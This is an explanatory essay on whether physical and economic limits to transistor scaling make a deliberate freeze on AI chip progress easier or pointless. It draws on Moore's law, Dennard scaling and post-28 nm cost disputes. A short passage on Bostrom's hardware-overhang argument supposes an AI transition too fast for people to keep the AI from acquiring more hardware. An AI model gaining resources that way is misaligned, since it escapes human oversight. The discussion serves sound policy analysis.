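# Whether the limits of transistor scaling make a deliberate hardware freeze easier or unnecessary

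## What a hardware freeze would stop

A hardware freeze is a deliberate halt, by law or treaty, to improvements in the computer chips that train and run artificial intelligence. Proponents think that advanced AI may become dangerous before anyone learns to control it. They focus on chips because computing is perhaps the easiest of AI's major inputs to adjust in a way that others can verify, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Early proponents assumed that chips would otherwise keep improving at a regular pace. Progress has since become slower and more expensive, for physical and economic reasons, which might make a freeze easier to impose or make it pointless.

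### Chips, fabs and Moore's law

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one of its terminals, the gate, controls whether current flows through it. In factories called fabs, chipmakers build transistors by the billion on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon about 300 millimetres across in modern plants, and then cut the wafer into chips. Stanford's *Emerging Technology Review* for 2026 notes that a fab can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build.

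A process node is one generation of manufacturing technology. Each new node lets designers fit more transistors into the same area, which engineers call transistor scaling. Node names such as "7 nm" have been only labels, not measurements, for at least a decade. *Moore on Moore*, an essay in the newsletter The Chip Letter, cites an industry road map in which a "5 nm" chip's gates repeat every 48 nanometres and its metal wires every 36.

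Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore, who was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor when he published the prediction behind it. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, was writing about cost as much as about size. He asked how many components (transistors, resistors and so on) a chip should carry if the aim is to make each component as cheap as possible. The piece of silicon and its package cost about the same whether a simple circuit has ten components or twenty, so at first the cost per component falls almost in proportion as the number rises. But more components also mean more chances for a defect to ruin the whole chip, and the yield, the share of chips that work, goes down. Roughly:

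cost per component = F ÷ (n × Y(n))

where F is the cost of making one chip, n the number of components on it and Y(n) the yield. If F stays fixed, the cheapest chip is the one at which 1% more components would lose 1% of the working chips.

In 1965 that minimum lay at about 50 components. Moore observed that the "complexity for minimum component costs" had been doubling every year. He expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make, and 65,000 by 1975. He had drawn his line through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the article. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, the version people now call Moore's law. The popular figure of 18 months came from Dave House, a colleague at Intel, who was talking about computer performance.

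Popular versions of Moore's law usually leave out cost, which matters a good deal for a freeze. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled while the price of each transistor stayed the same, the chip would cost twice as much. Engineers could keep shrinking transistors for years after shrinking had stopped making computing cheaper.

### Why anyone would want one

The case for a freeze rests on the falling cost of a given AI ability. Training a program to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) cite this example in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* and distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model of a given quality. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the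 biggest spenders stay ahead. Together, these effects imply that a dangerous ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, will probably appear first in the models of a few rich developers and later come within reach of everyone else. Governments can use the time in between to prepare, and anything that slows the fall in cost gives them more of it.

How short that time might be depends on how fast hardware and algorithms improve. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, estimates that if both kept improving at recent rates, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual fall, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The trend may not hold for ten years, and the report acknowledges that each rate is uncertain. But even if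 the cost only halved each year, the same job would cost about $1 million after a decade.

An older argument concerns the arrival of the first machine as capable as a human being. Anders Sandberg described it in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk he had given with Carl Shulman. If only software is missing, chips keep improving while researchers search for the right idea, and by the time somebody finds it the world has far more computing power than one such machine needs. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". Its owner could run many copies at once, or very fast ones, and the change would be abrupt. He mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as a possible precaution, but asked who would want to do that. Two years later, the essayist Gwern identified the fabs as the place to apply pressure in *Slowing Moore's Law*.

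The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He took what he called an impersonal perspective, which counts people who might live in the future as well as those alive now. *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's notes on the chapter for a reading group, set out the steps. Faster hardware progress brings machine intelligence sooner, which is probably bad because it leaves less time to prepare. Plentiful hardware also lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built. It makes a hardware overhang more likely, and with it a transition too fast for anyone to respond or to keep the AI from getting more hardware. It also helps small projects compete, and they may care less about safety. Bostrom thought a fast transition could also be an advantage, because it makes a single power more likely to end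 up in charge, but on balance he preferred slower hardware progress.

In the notes, Kenzi Amodei also objects to Bostrom's suggestion that existing hardware was already good enough for most of the uses that help people communicate and deliberate. She answered that someone in the 1800s could have said the same about machines and would have been wrong. She also doubted that waiting is as safe as Bostrom supposed. No one has seen a trace of an alien civilisation, which may mean that something usually destroys civilisations before they spread through space. A runaway AI would spread and be visible, so the cause is probably something else, and a slower route to AI means longer exposure to it. That argument rests on a long chain of guesses. The objection about the 1800s seems harder to dismiss, since it applies to any claim that a technology is already good enough.

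The conclusion reverses on a person-affecting view, which counts only the people who already exist. Most of them will die within the century, and advanced technology might save some if it is not delayed. Bostrom (2026) analyses the question from that view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and concludes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". He left the impersonal analysis for future work, so the newer paper does not retract his 2014 argument. Anyone who cites Bostrom in support of a freeze therefore needs to say which paper they mean and whose interests they are counting. Preferring slower hardware is also not enough to justify a ban, which has drawbacks of its own.

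### Three factors

How much a freeze would achieve depends on where AI's computing power comes from. A simple identity splits it up:

effective computing for AI = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Hardware spending multiplied by price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys, gives an amount of raw computation. This is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. Algorithmic efficiency converts raw computation into results. If a new training method reaches the same quality with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled, and each chip can do what three did before. Pilz and colleagues write the same chain with functions, where price-performance turns dollars into operations and algorithmic efficiency turns operations into a model's performance. Treating the chain as a plain product is a simplification, but it makes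 growth rates easy to combine.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending grows about 2.5 times a year, price-performance 1.5 times and algorithmic efficiency 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. Price-performance, the slowest of the three, supplies about a sixth of the total growth on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a lower estimate for price-performance, 1.3 times a year, which would reduce its share to about a ninth.

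The algorithmic figure is less certain because researchers must infer it from the falling cost of reaching the same score with successive models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates it from the prices customers pay to use language models. It considers only models whose weights anyone may download, where competition keeps profit margins thin, and adjusts for the falling price of hardware. It attributes the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to algorithms. Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate of about sixfold.

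Transistor scaling enters the identity only as one source of price-performance. Pilz and colleagues also credit chip designs specialised for AI and hardware that works with shorter, less precise numbers. The switch to shorter numbers alone raised price-performance by up to a factor of ten, and it does not require a new process node.

### Three kinds of freeze

"Freezing hardware" could mean at least three policies, which act on different parts of the identity. In the table, an AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's data-centre processors. The installed base is all the accelerators in working order at a given time.

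| Policy | What it forbids | What it leaves running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Node freeze | New process nodes | New chip designs on existing nodes, in any quantity; spending; algorithms |
| Performance freeze | Any AI accelerator with better price-performance than today's | Output of today's accelerators, in any quantity; spending; algorithms |
| Production halt | All new AI accelerators | The installed base; algorithms |

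A node freeze stops one source of improvement in price-performance but leaves designers free to look for others. A performance freeze is meant to stop all improvement in price-performance, but a company with a comfortable profit margin could break the rule by cutting the price of an unchanged chip. A regulator would therefore have to set a reference price or define the ban in terms of the chip's design. Neither policy would limit spending, so a rich developer could still buy more of the same chips.

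If chip production halts, more money can buy only a larger share of the existing accelerators, whose number shrinks as they wear out. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes a moratorium on chip production because the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would instead track new chips and cap the size of training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* considers a milder measure, a quota on chip output that would limit the computing power available to AI, but warns that a crude quota would have several drawbacks.

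None of the three policies covers algorithms. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that better hardware improves only chips bought afterward, while better software improves every chip already in use. If production halted, the stock of accelerators would therefore shrink, but better software might still make the remaining ones more useful.

### What "easier" and "unnecessary" would mean

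The claim that slower scaling makes a freeze easier combines three claims. The first is that fewer parties have to agree. A node freeze needs the consent of every company able to develop a new node and of the governments that can compel them, so agreement would be easier if the list of such companies were shrinking. The second is that signatories give up less progress, as measured by the yearly gain from a new node. The third is that violators gain less. If a secret fab on a forbidden node would make chips only slightly better than the legal ones, few governments would take the risk of building it. But if signatories give up little because new nodes bring little, the ban will not hold AI back much either.

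"Unnecessary" is a more demanding claim. It means that the cost of a dangerous capability stops falling by itself. That cost follows from the identity:

cost of a capability = K ÷ (price-performance × algorithmic efficiency)

where K is the number of operations that the capability would take with today's algorithms. Spending has dropped out, since a bigger budget brings a capability sooner but does not make it cheaper. For the cost to level off, the product of the other two factors has to stop growing. Price-performance might stall alone, and a performance freeze would then forbid something that had already ceased to happen, yet the capability would go on getting cheaper as fast as algorithms improved.

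A third view, opposed to both claims, is that the industry responds to slower transistor scaling with better designs, larger budgets and cleverer training methods, so effective computing grows much as before. A node freeze might then be easy to agree on because it would no longer restrict anything important.

Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives an example that both supports and complicates this view. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which export controls had cut off from the best chips, trained its V3 model in 2.8 million processor-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.8 million, on more powerful processors. Those figures cover only the final training runs, not the earlier experiments, but an elevenfold gap is hard to explain without better algorithms. Epoch AI adds that DeepSeek's most helpful innovations work best at large scale. If that is true of algorithmic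 progress in general, a stall in hardware, deliberate or not, would eventually slow algorithmic progress too.

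## The end of Dennard scaling in the mid-2000s

For about thirty years, shrinking a transistor also made it faster and reduced its power use. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s, although transistors kept shrinking. It is the clearest case of a scaling law hitting a physical limit, so it gives some evidence of what happens to computing when all chipmakers lose one way of improving chips at the same time.

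### How the rule works

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues sought to shorten a transistor's channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current, from the usual five micrometres to one. Shortening the channel alone makes the transistor turn on too easily, because the voltage at the channel's far end begins to interfere with the gate.

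Their solution was to reduce all lengths, widths and thicknesses by the same factor k, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate. The voltage also falls by k, and the concentration of the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties rises by k. Since voltage and distance shrink in proportion, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like the large one.

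The gate and the channel form a capacitor, two conductors with an insulator between them, and switching the transistor means charging or discharging it. Its capacitance C is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The current I falls by k. The rest follows:

- capacitance: (1/k²) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k
- energy per switching, CV²: (1/k) × (1/k²) = 1/k³
- switching time, CV/I: (1/k) × (1/k) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k, so speed rises by k
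- power per transistor, energy times speed: (1/k³) × k = 1/k²
- power per unit of area: (1/k²) ÷ (1/k²) = 1

Under Dennard scaling by a factor of k, a designer can pack k² times as many transistors into the same area and run them k times faster without having more heat to remove. Dennard and colleagues wrote that "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

They also tested the rule on real transistors with k = 5. When they plotted the small device's voltages and currents on scales reduced by a factor of five, the curves looked much like those of the large one. They thought the exact match in current was partly luck, since they were unsure of the channel lengths. More careful measurements showed that charge moved about 10% less easily in the more heavily doped silicon.

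A typical new node used a k of about 1.4, which roughly doubles the number of transistors per unit area. The table shows the effects of one such step, first under Dennard scaling and then with the voltage unchanged. Each figure is a multiple of the value before the step.

| Quantity | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per area | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
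| Voltage | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Energy per switching | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Power per area | 1 | 1.96 | 1.4 |

At a fixed voltage, each new generation of smaller transistors nearly doubles the heat from each square millimetre of chip if clock speed keeps rising, and raises it by 40% if clock speed stays constant. Over five generations, that heat would grow 29-fold with rising clock speeds and more than fivefold with constant ones.

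### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current. The gate holds back the electrons in the channel with an energy barrier, but heat gives some electrons enough energy to get over it. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so the leakage depends on the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on:

leakage ∝ 10^(−threshold voltage ÷ S)

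S is the voltage change that alters the leakage tenfold. Its minimum is the thermal voltage (about 26 millivolts at room temperature) multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 60 millivolts. This minimum depends on temperature and does not shrink with the transistor.

Dennard's one-micrometre device had a threshold of about 0.4 volts. Another scaling step of k = 1.4 would lower the threshold to 0.29 volts and, in an ideal transistor, multiply leakage by about 80. The step after that would multiply it by a further 23. When thresholds were around 2 volts, as in the commercial devices of 1974, leakage was so small that chipmakers could tolerate several such increases. By the 2000s they had used up that margin. They also could not cut the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, because the supply has to exceed the threshold by enough to switch the transistor quickly and reliably.

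Dennard and colleagues knew about this flaw and noted that lowering the operating temperature by the same factor k would fix the leakage. But it would also change how easily charge moves, which would upset the rest of the rule. For k = 1.4, the temperature would have to drop from 27 °C to about −59 °C in a single generation. They wrote that anyone who wanted to run chips at room temperature had to accept that this property would not scale. They were mainly worried about memory chips, which store data as small charges that leak away.

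Another limit was the thickness of the insulator under the gate, which had to shrink with every generation. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) describes it as having reached a practical limit of several atoms. Current leaks through a layer this thin, and a few missing atoms can change how the transistor performs.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage power rose from about 0.01% of switching power at the 1-micrometre node to about 10% at 100 nanometres. Industry forecasts from the early 2000s had leakage overtaking switching power before the end of the decade. That did not happen, and a 2014 study found that leakage made up less than 2% of a processor's energy use. The threat was real, but designers had ways to limit it. They can choose a threshold voltage that keeps leakage acceptable,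 though the supply voltage then has to stay high too. They also changed the shape of the transistor. In the FinFET, the gate wraps around three sides of an upright silicon fin, which reduces leakage by giving the gate better control of the channel.

Supply voltage fell much less than Dennard's rule required. *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon* (Hardavellas, 2012) reports that transistor counts had grown tenfold over the previous decade, while supply voltage had dropped by only 30%. If chips stayed the same size, transistor dimensions shrank by a factor of k = 3.2, and under Dennard's rule the voltage should have fallen by the same factor, a drop of 68%.

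Supply voltage can still go lower. Markov puts the limit at around 200 millivolts, about a fifth of what was usual in 2014, and simple circuits have reached it. Circuits that run near or below the threshold voltage may use a hundred times less energy, but they are slow. When Dennard scaling ended, chipmakers lost the ability to lower voltage and raise speed at the same time.

### Flat clocks and more cores

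In 2004 Intel cancelled a processor meant to run at 4 gigahertz, or four billion clock cycles a second, because it produced too much heat in too small an area to cool conveniently. Markov recalls that industry road maps once predicted 10 gigahertz for the 45 nm node, but chips on that node ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. The magazine Asterisk describes clock speeds as flat since 2004, which is roughly right, although some processors have run a little faster. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, runs at 1.83 gigahertz, less than half the speed planned for the cancelled Intel processor.

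Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip, because several slow cores can do the same work as one fast core using less power. Switching power is proportional to clock speed and to the square of the voltage. If two cores split one core's work, each can run at half the speed, and slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. If the voltage is 20% lower, the pair uses 2 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.64 of the original switching power.

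Adding cores only helps if the work can be split. A program in which a tenth of the steps must happen one after another can never run more than ten times faster, however many cores it has. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Until about 2004, someone with an ordinary program could wait two years and buy a computer that ran it much faster. Afterward, programmers often had to rewrite their software to get a similar gain, and for some programs no rewriting would help.

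The shift also explains how Moore's law survived. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, a chip that kept gaining transistors would eventually melt. That holds if all the transistors stay as active as before while clock speeds keep rising. Transistor counts could keep rising because clock speeds stayed flat and part of the chip was idle at any moment, but each new transistor was less useful than the last.

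### The dark silicon forecast

Several researchers concluded that adding cores would soon stop working too. The best-known forecast is *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011). "Dark silicon" is the part of a chip that must stay switched off because powering the whole chip at once would produce too much heat.

"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" combined three models. The first projected how transistors would improve from the 45 nm node to an expected 8 nm node, using either the industry's road map or more cautious predictions. The second used data on 152 real processors to work out the least power and area that a core of a given speed requires. The third estimated how fast chips built from such cores would run twelve test programs, in which 75% to 99.99% of the work could run in parallel. The cores on each chip could together use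 at most 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, the same as the cores on a four-core Intel processor at 45 nm.

Even with the road map's optimistic figures, 21% of the chip would be dark at 22 nm and more than half at 8 nm. The best designs would run the test programs 7.9 times faster on average by 2024, whereas doubling performance with each of five generations would have made them 32 times faster. The "nearly 24-fold gap" in the abstract is the difference between 32 and 7.9; the ratio is about four. With the cautious predictions, the speed-up would be only about 3.5 times. Chips built like graphics processors (GPUs), with many simple cores, would be only 2.7 times faster even under the optimistic assumptions.

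Both the power limit and the programs' limited parallelism held back performance. When the researchers raised the parallel share of the programs to 99% but kept the power limit, most ran only about 15 times faster. When they allowed up to 500 watts but left the programs unchanged, eight of the twelve ran no more than 10 times faster.

Parallel chips later appear to have done much better. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the number of 32-bit operations GPUs performed per joule doubled about every 2.7 years over the 15 years to 2023, which is a factor of 47, or 13 per decade. A chip's speed at fixed power rises in line with its efficiency, so the 47 should be compared with the forecast factor of 2.7 for GPU-like chips. Real GPUs did not keep to a fixed power budget either. The H100 uses several hundred watts, and *Asterisk* puts the doubling time for GPU operations per second at roughly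 two years.

The comparison is not quite fair to Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, because operations per joule measure what a chip can do at its peak, while they were predicting the speed of whole programs, including time spent waiting for memory and running steps that cannot be done in parallel. They also noticed an important exception in ray tracing, a graphics task that splits into a huge number of independent pieces. Their method predicted that the best chip for it at 8 nm would have 4,864 cores and be only 8% dark. Neural network arithmetic is mostly multiplication of large matrices, which splits up in much the same way. So the forecast may have been reasonable for the software that most people ran in 2011, but it was a poor guide to AI.

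Dark silicon was also disputed from the start. Markov repeated a prediction that 99% of the chip would soon be dark, but Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar had already rejected the premise in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (2011). A company that cannot power a whole chip at full speed can make a smaller chip, or run all the cores more slowly at a lower voltage, which Markov calls "dim silicon". For work that splits easily, many dim cores are often better than a few at full speed.

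### Energy efficiency before and after

The number of operations that computers performed per joule doubled about every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and about every 2.7 years afterward, according to figures that Ho and colleagues cite. The improvement per decade therefore fell from about a hundredfold to about thirteenfold. Electronic Design's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* (2016) gives nearly the same doubling times, 1.6 and 2.6 years, and a total gain of more than ten-billionfold between the mid-1940s and 2000.

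Dennard's rule predicts a rate close to the older one. One scaling step of k = 1.4 cuts the energy per switching event by a factor of 2.7. If each step takes two years, efficiency doubles every 1.4 years. The match must be partly a coincidence, because the historical trend begins with vacuum tubes.

The break was hard to see at the time. In a November 2010 talk, which took much of its historical data from Koomey (2010), the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey still presented a single doubling time of 1.6 years since the 1940s as his key result. Five years later, Koomey (2015), in *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”, is in IEEE Spectrum this month*, gave a slower doubling time of 2.7 years for the period after 2000. A government that wanted to know whether hardware progress had stalled by itself, making a freeze unnecessary, might have to wait a similar time for a clear answer.

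These rates describe chips at full output. Phones and laptops are idle most of the time, so better standby modes helped them a great deal. Koomey (2016), in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, reports that "typical use" efficiency, which counts idle time, improved faster than peak efficiency from 2008 to 2016. That faster improvement matters little for an AI data centre, whose owner wants expensive chips to be busy around the clock.

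### What the case implies for a freeze

The voltage limit applied to every chipmaker in every country, like a ban that no secret fab could evade. Even so, computers became about thirteen times more efficient in each following decade, and Ho and colleagues estimate that the ceiling is roughly two hundred times the 2023 level. This is evidence against expecting hardware progress to end when one source of it does.

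But the engineers who worked around the limit still had new process nodes, which a node freeze would take away. Hardavellas's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. With tenfold more transistors in the same area, the capacitance of each falls by a factor of about 3.2, and a 30% drop in voltage roughly halves V². Together these cut the energy each transistor uses to switch by a factor of about 6.5 in a decade. If total efficiency rose thirteenfold, only a factor of two is left for better design and everything else. The estimate ignores the energy used by the wires between transistors and combines figures from different sets of chips, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. Still, it suggests that new nodes supplied most of the gain even after Dennard scaling had ended. A node freeze in the early 2000s would probably have slowed efficiency gains much more than the voltage limit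 did.

Designers might have tried harder under such a freeze. The 32-bit figures also leave out the large gains that GPU makers later found in specialised circuits and shorter number formats. The history of the 2000s does not show how large those gains would have been on a fixed node.

The end of Dennard scaling shows that a limit on hardware can change which kinds of computing improve fastest. After 2004, tasks that had to run in sequence gained little from each new chip, while tasks that could be spread over thousands of slow cores gained a lot. Nobody planned this for AI. GPUs already existed for computer games, and neural networks happened to need the kind of computing that was still improving quickly. A freeze that blocks one kind of improvement would also push designers toward whatever it leaves open, so anyone planning a freeze would need to check whether AI workloads would gain from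 that shift.

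## Cost per transistor since the 28 nm node

Transistors kept shrinking after Dennard scaling ended, but Moore's original law was about making them cheaper. Analysts have argued for more than a decade over whether the cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28 nm node, which TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) put into mass production in about 2012. TSMC is the largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Chipmakers keep their costs secret, so most figures in the dispute come from models, leaked prices or companies with a commercial interest in the answer.

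### From wafer to transistor

A fab processes a whole wafer at a time, so a transistor costs as much as the wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it:

cost per transistor = wafer cost ÷ (usable area × density × yield)

If usable area and yield stay the same, a new node makes transistors cheaper only when density rises by a larger factor than wafer cost. Usable area is the wafer's area minus its rim and the narrow lanes where a saw separates the chips. Density is the number of transistors per square millimetre. Yield is the share of chips that work, as in Moore's 1965 analysis.

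If a new node doubles transistor density and makes the wafer 20% more expensive, the cost per transistor falls to 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6 of its old value. In a 2020 talk on the trade site SemiWiki, the cost analyst Scotten Jones estimated that the cost per transistor fell to about 0.6 of its previous value with each node from 130 nm to 28 nm.

According to Hutcheson's *Moore's Law broken?*, Moore said in the 1990s that his law would fail if the cost of a given area of silicon rose by more than 30%, presumably from one node to the next. A 30% rise still makes each transistor 35% cheaper if density doubles, but 13% more expensive if density increases by only 15%, as at TSMC's 2 nm node.

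### The claim that costs stopped falling

Up to 28 nm, fabs could print each layer of a chip with a single exposure to light. Later nodes had patterns too fine for that, so fabs split a layer between two or three exposures. Nobody at a chipmaking conference covered by SemiWiki seriously disputed that the extra exposures made wafers much more expensive.

Zvi Or-Bach (2014), in *28 nm*, concluded that chipmakers could still fit more transistors on a chip but no longer at a lower cost each, because the extra expense had cancelled the savings from shrinking. Or-Bach did not build his own cost model but drew on other people's work, including a chart of printing costs from the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, a chart of wafer prices from Nvidia, and calculations by Handel Jones of the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). Handel Jones is a different person from Scotten Jones, who disagrees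 with him.

Or-Bach also pointed to SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. Over the two nodes after 28 nm, up to four times as many logic gates might fit into the same area, but only about 1.1 times as much SRAM. He cited an estimate that SRAM filled more than 65% of an average chip, with another 10% or more going to input, output and analog circuits that barely shrink. Taking those shares at their minimum, the new chip's area as a fraction of the old is:

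0.65 ÷ 1.1 + 0.10 + 0.25 ÷ 4 = 0.75

A wafer that cost 33% more would cancel the saving, but the result depends heavily on the kind of chip. Scotten Jones later looked at ten processors from the 7 nm and 5 nm generations, including an Nvidia GPU. In a 2024 talk on SemiWiki, he put memory at slightly less than a third of their area and logic at slightly less than half. With those shares and Or-Bach's scaling factors, the chip would shrink to about 62% of its old area, and the wafer could cost about 60% more before the saving disappeared.

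IBS's projections changed over the years. In 2012 the firm projected that a logic gate would cost more at the 20 nm and 16/14 nm nodes than before, and Jones (2014), in *FinFETs Not the Best Silicon Road*, repeated the claim. Jones (2015), in *10nm Chips Promise Lower Costs*, expected lower costs at 10 nm, but by 2016 he was again predicting that costs would not fall. He explained that the number of gates on a wafer grows faster than the wafer's cost, but that yield drops as features get smaller. He accepted that gates could become cheaper if yield stayed constant. The forum user witeken, in *Handel Jones*, objected that Jones's chart required yield to fall about as fast as density rose, which seemed like too large a drop. Other users suspected Jones of favouring FD-SOI, a flat transistor design that competes with the FinFET. Or-Bach (2016), in *Moore’s Law did indeed stop at 28nm*, mentions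 that IBS presented its table that year at an FD-SOI event.

Many apparently separate claims about rising costs after 28 nm go back to one source, IBS. *Moore's Law at 50* (McLellan, 2016) reports that Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM said all the graphs of this rise came from a single IBS report based on a model. The Asterisk article on AI progress after Moore's law also used an IBS chart. A 2016 Samsung slide that put the lowest cost per transistor at 28 nm may be better evidence, since Samsung runs its own fabs.

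Milind Shah, whom TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years* identifies as Google's head of chip packaging, repeated the claim at an engineering conference in 2023. He said that each node used to cut costs to 0.7 of their previous level, but that this stalled at 28 nm and cost "remains flat gen over gen", as Or-Bach reported. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, his chart shows the cost of 100 million transistors relative to 28 nm, with later nodes level or slightly higher. Google has no fabs, so it knows first-hand only the prices its suppliers charge, which include their profit.

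### Estimates that show costs still falling

In *Moore's Law*, Intel's manufacturing chief, William Holt (2016), agreed that the cost per unit area was rising faster than before. But he claimed that Intel had offset this by increasing density more than usual, keeping cost per transistor on its historical downward trend. *Intel -- The Litmus Test* (Or-Bach, 2015) reports that a chart from another Intel speaker showed the decline speeding up at 14 nm and 10 nm. Intel knew its own costs and outside analysts did not, but it also had an incentive to reassure investors, and the 10 nm figure was still a forecast.

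Scotten Jones made the most detailed independent case that cost per transistor kept falling. His 2020 model calculates the cost of a wafer in a newly built fab of average size and divides it by transistor density. In the model, costs fall more slowly at 20 nm and 16/14 nm because the foundries chose not to shrink their circuits much when they introduced FinFETs. He thought this slowdown had led many people to conclude wrongly that costs had stopped falling. From 16/14 nm onward, he expected each node to cut cost per transistor to 72% of the previous node's, and to 87% after about 2.5 nm.

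After four such steps, a transistor at 3 nm would cost 0.72⁴ = 0.27 times as much as one at 16 nm. Shah's chart implies that the 3 nm transistor would cost about the same or more. Some of this gap arises because Jones's estimate excludes packaging, testing, design, masks (the templates that print each layer) and losses from faulty chips.

The cost of masks matters little to a company that makes millions of chips. Scotten Jones's *Economics in the 3D Era* (2020) puts a mask set at $1.2 million at 28 nm and $10.5 million at 7 nm. Spread over 100,000 wafers, the 7 nm masks add $105 to each wafer, but over 100 wafers they add $105,000. Yeric similarly found that the cost per transistor kept falling for products selling 100 million units but fell much more slowly for those selling 300,000. Small buyers could therefore see the cost per transistor level off while phone makers still saw it fall.

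Jones also used densities that may have been too high. His table lists TSMC's 5 nm node, N5, at 1.82 times the density of its 7 nm node, close to TSMC's claim of 1.84. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) cites measurements showing that the real gain was about 1.52 times. At that density, an expected cost reduction of 28% shrinks to 14%.

TSMC has defended Moore's law without publishing a cost per transistor. The Taipei Times (2019) reported that its chairman, Mark Liu, called the law alive and well. TSMC's *Moore's Law is not Dead* describes the law as being about density and notes that a chip's cost is proportional to its area. Within one node, every square millimetre costs the same, so a smaller design is cheaper. If a new node makes each square millimetre more expensive, however, a smaller chip is not necessarily cheaper. In *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens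 up on process technology development*, Shilov asked about shrinking density gains, and Zhang answered that power efficiency was improving by about 30% per generation. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it doesn't care if Moore's Law is alive or dead*, Zhang complained that observers define the law too narrowly. Customers may well care more about power than about cost per transistor, but his answer does not show whether that cost is falling.

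Together, the estimates suggest that transistors kept getting cheaper after 28 nm for simple logic made in very large volumes, though more slowly than before. For whole chips with plenty of memory, the cost per transistor probably stayed close to flat. "Flat since 28 nm" therefore reasonably summarizes what many buyers experienced, but it is too strong as a statement about manufacturing.

### The newest nodes

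At 3 nm, the two sides nearly agree. Patel and Ahmad compared N5 with N3E, the version of TSMC's 3 nm node that they expected most customers to use. They estimated that density rose by up to 56% and wafer cost by about 35%. Cost per transistor would therefore fall by up to about 13% (1.35 / 1.56 ≈ 0.87), which they round to 15% and call the weakest improvement for a major node in more than 50 years. For a typical chip that is half logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog, they expected density to rise by 30%, partly because the SRAM cell is the same size on N3E as on N5. Cost per transistor would then rise by about 4%, which they call "effectively flat".

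By 2024 Scotten Jones also expected logic transistors to become more expensive at 2 nm. His 2020 forecast had assumed TSMC's step after 3 nm would raise density by 40%, but TSMC announced an increase of just over 15% for N2, its 2 nm node. He expected a larger shrink at the next generation, 14A, and described the overall cost reduction over the next ten years as modest.

Whether a transistor costs more on N2 than on N3 depends on the price of an N3 wafer. TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025) gives an average N3 price of $25,000 to $27,000. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists rumoured N3 prices of $18,000 to $20,000 and describes all its figures as approximate, because large customers like Apple pay less. The table assumes equal yields and density gains of 15% for N2 and 7% to 10% for A16, the next node.

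| Step | Old wafer price | New wafer price | Change in price per transistor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N3 to N2 | $20,000 | $30,000 | +30% |
| N3 to N2 | $25,000 | $30,000 | +4% |
| N3 to N2 | $27,000 | $30,000 | −3% |
| N2 to A16 (rumour) | $30,000 | $45,000 | +36% to +40% |

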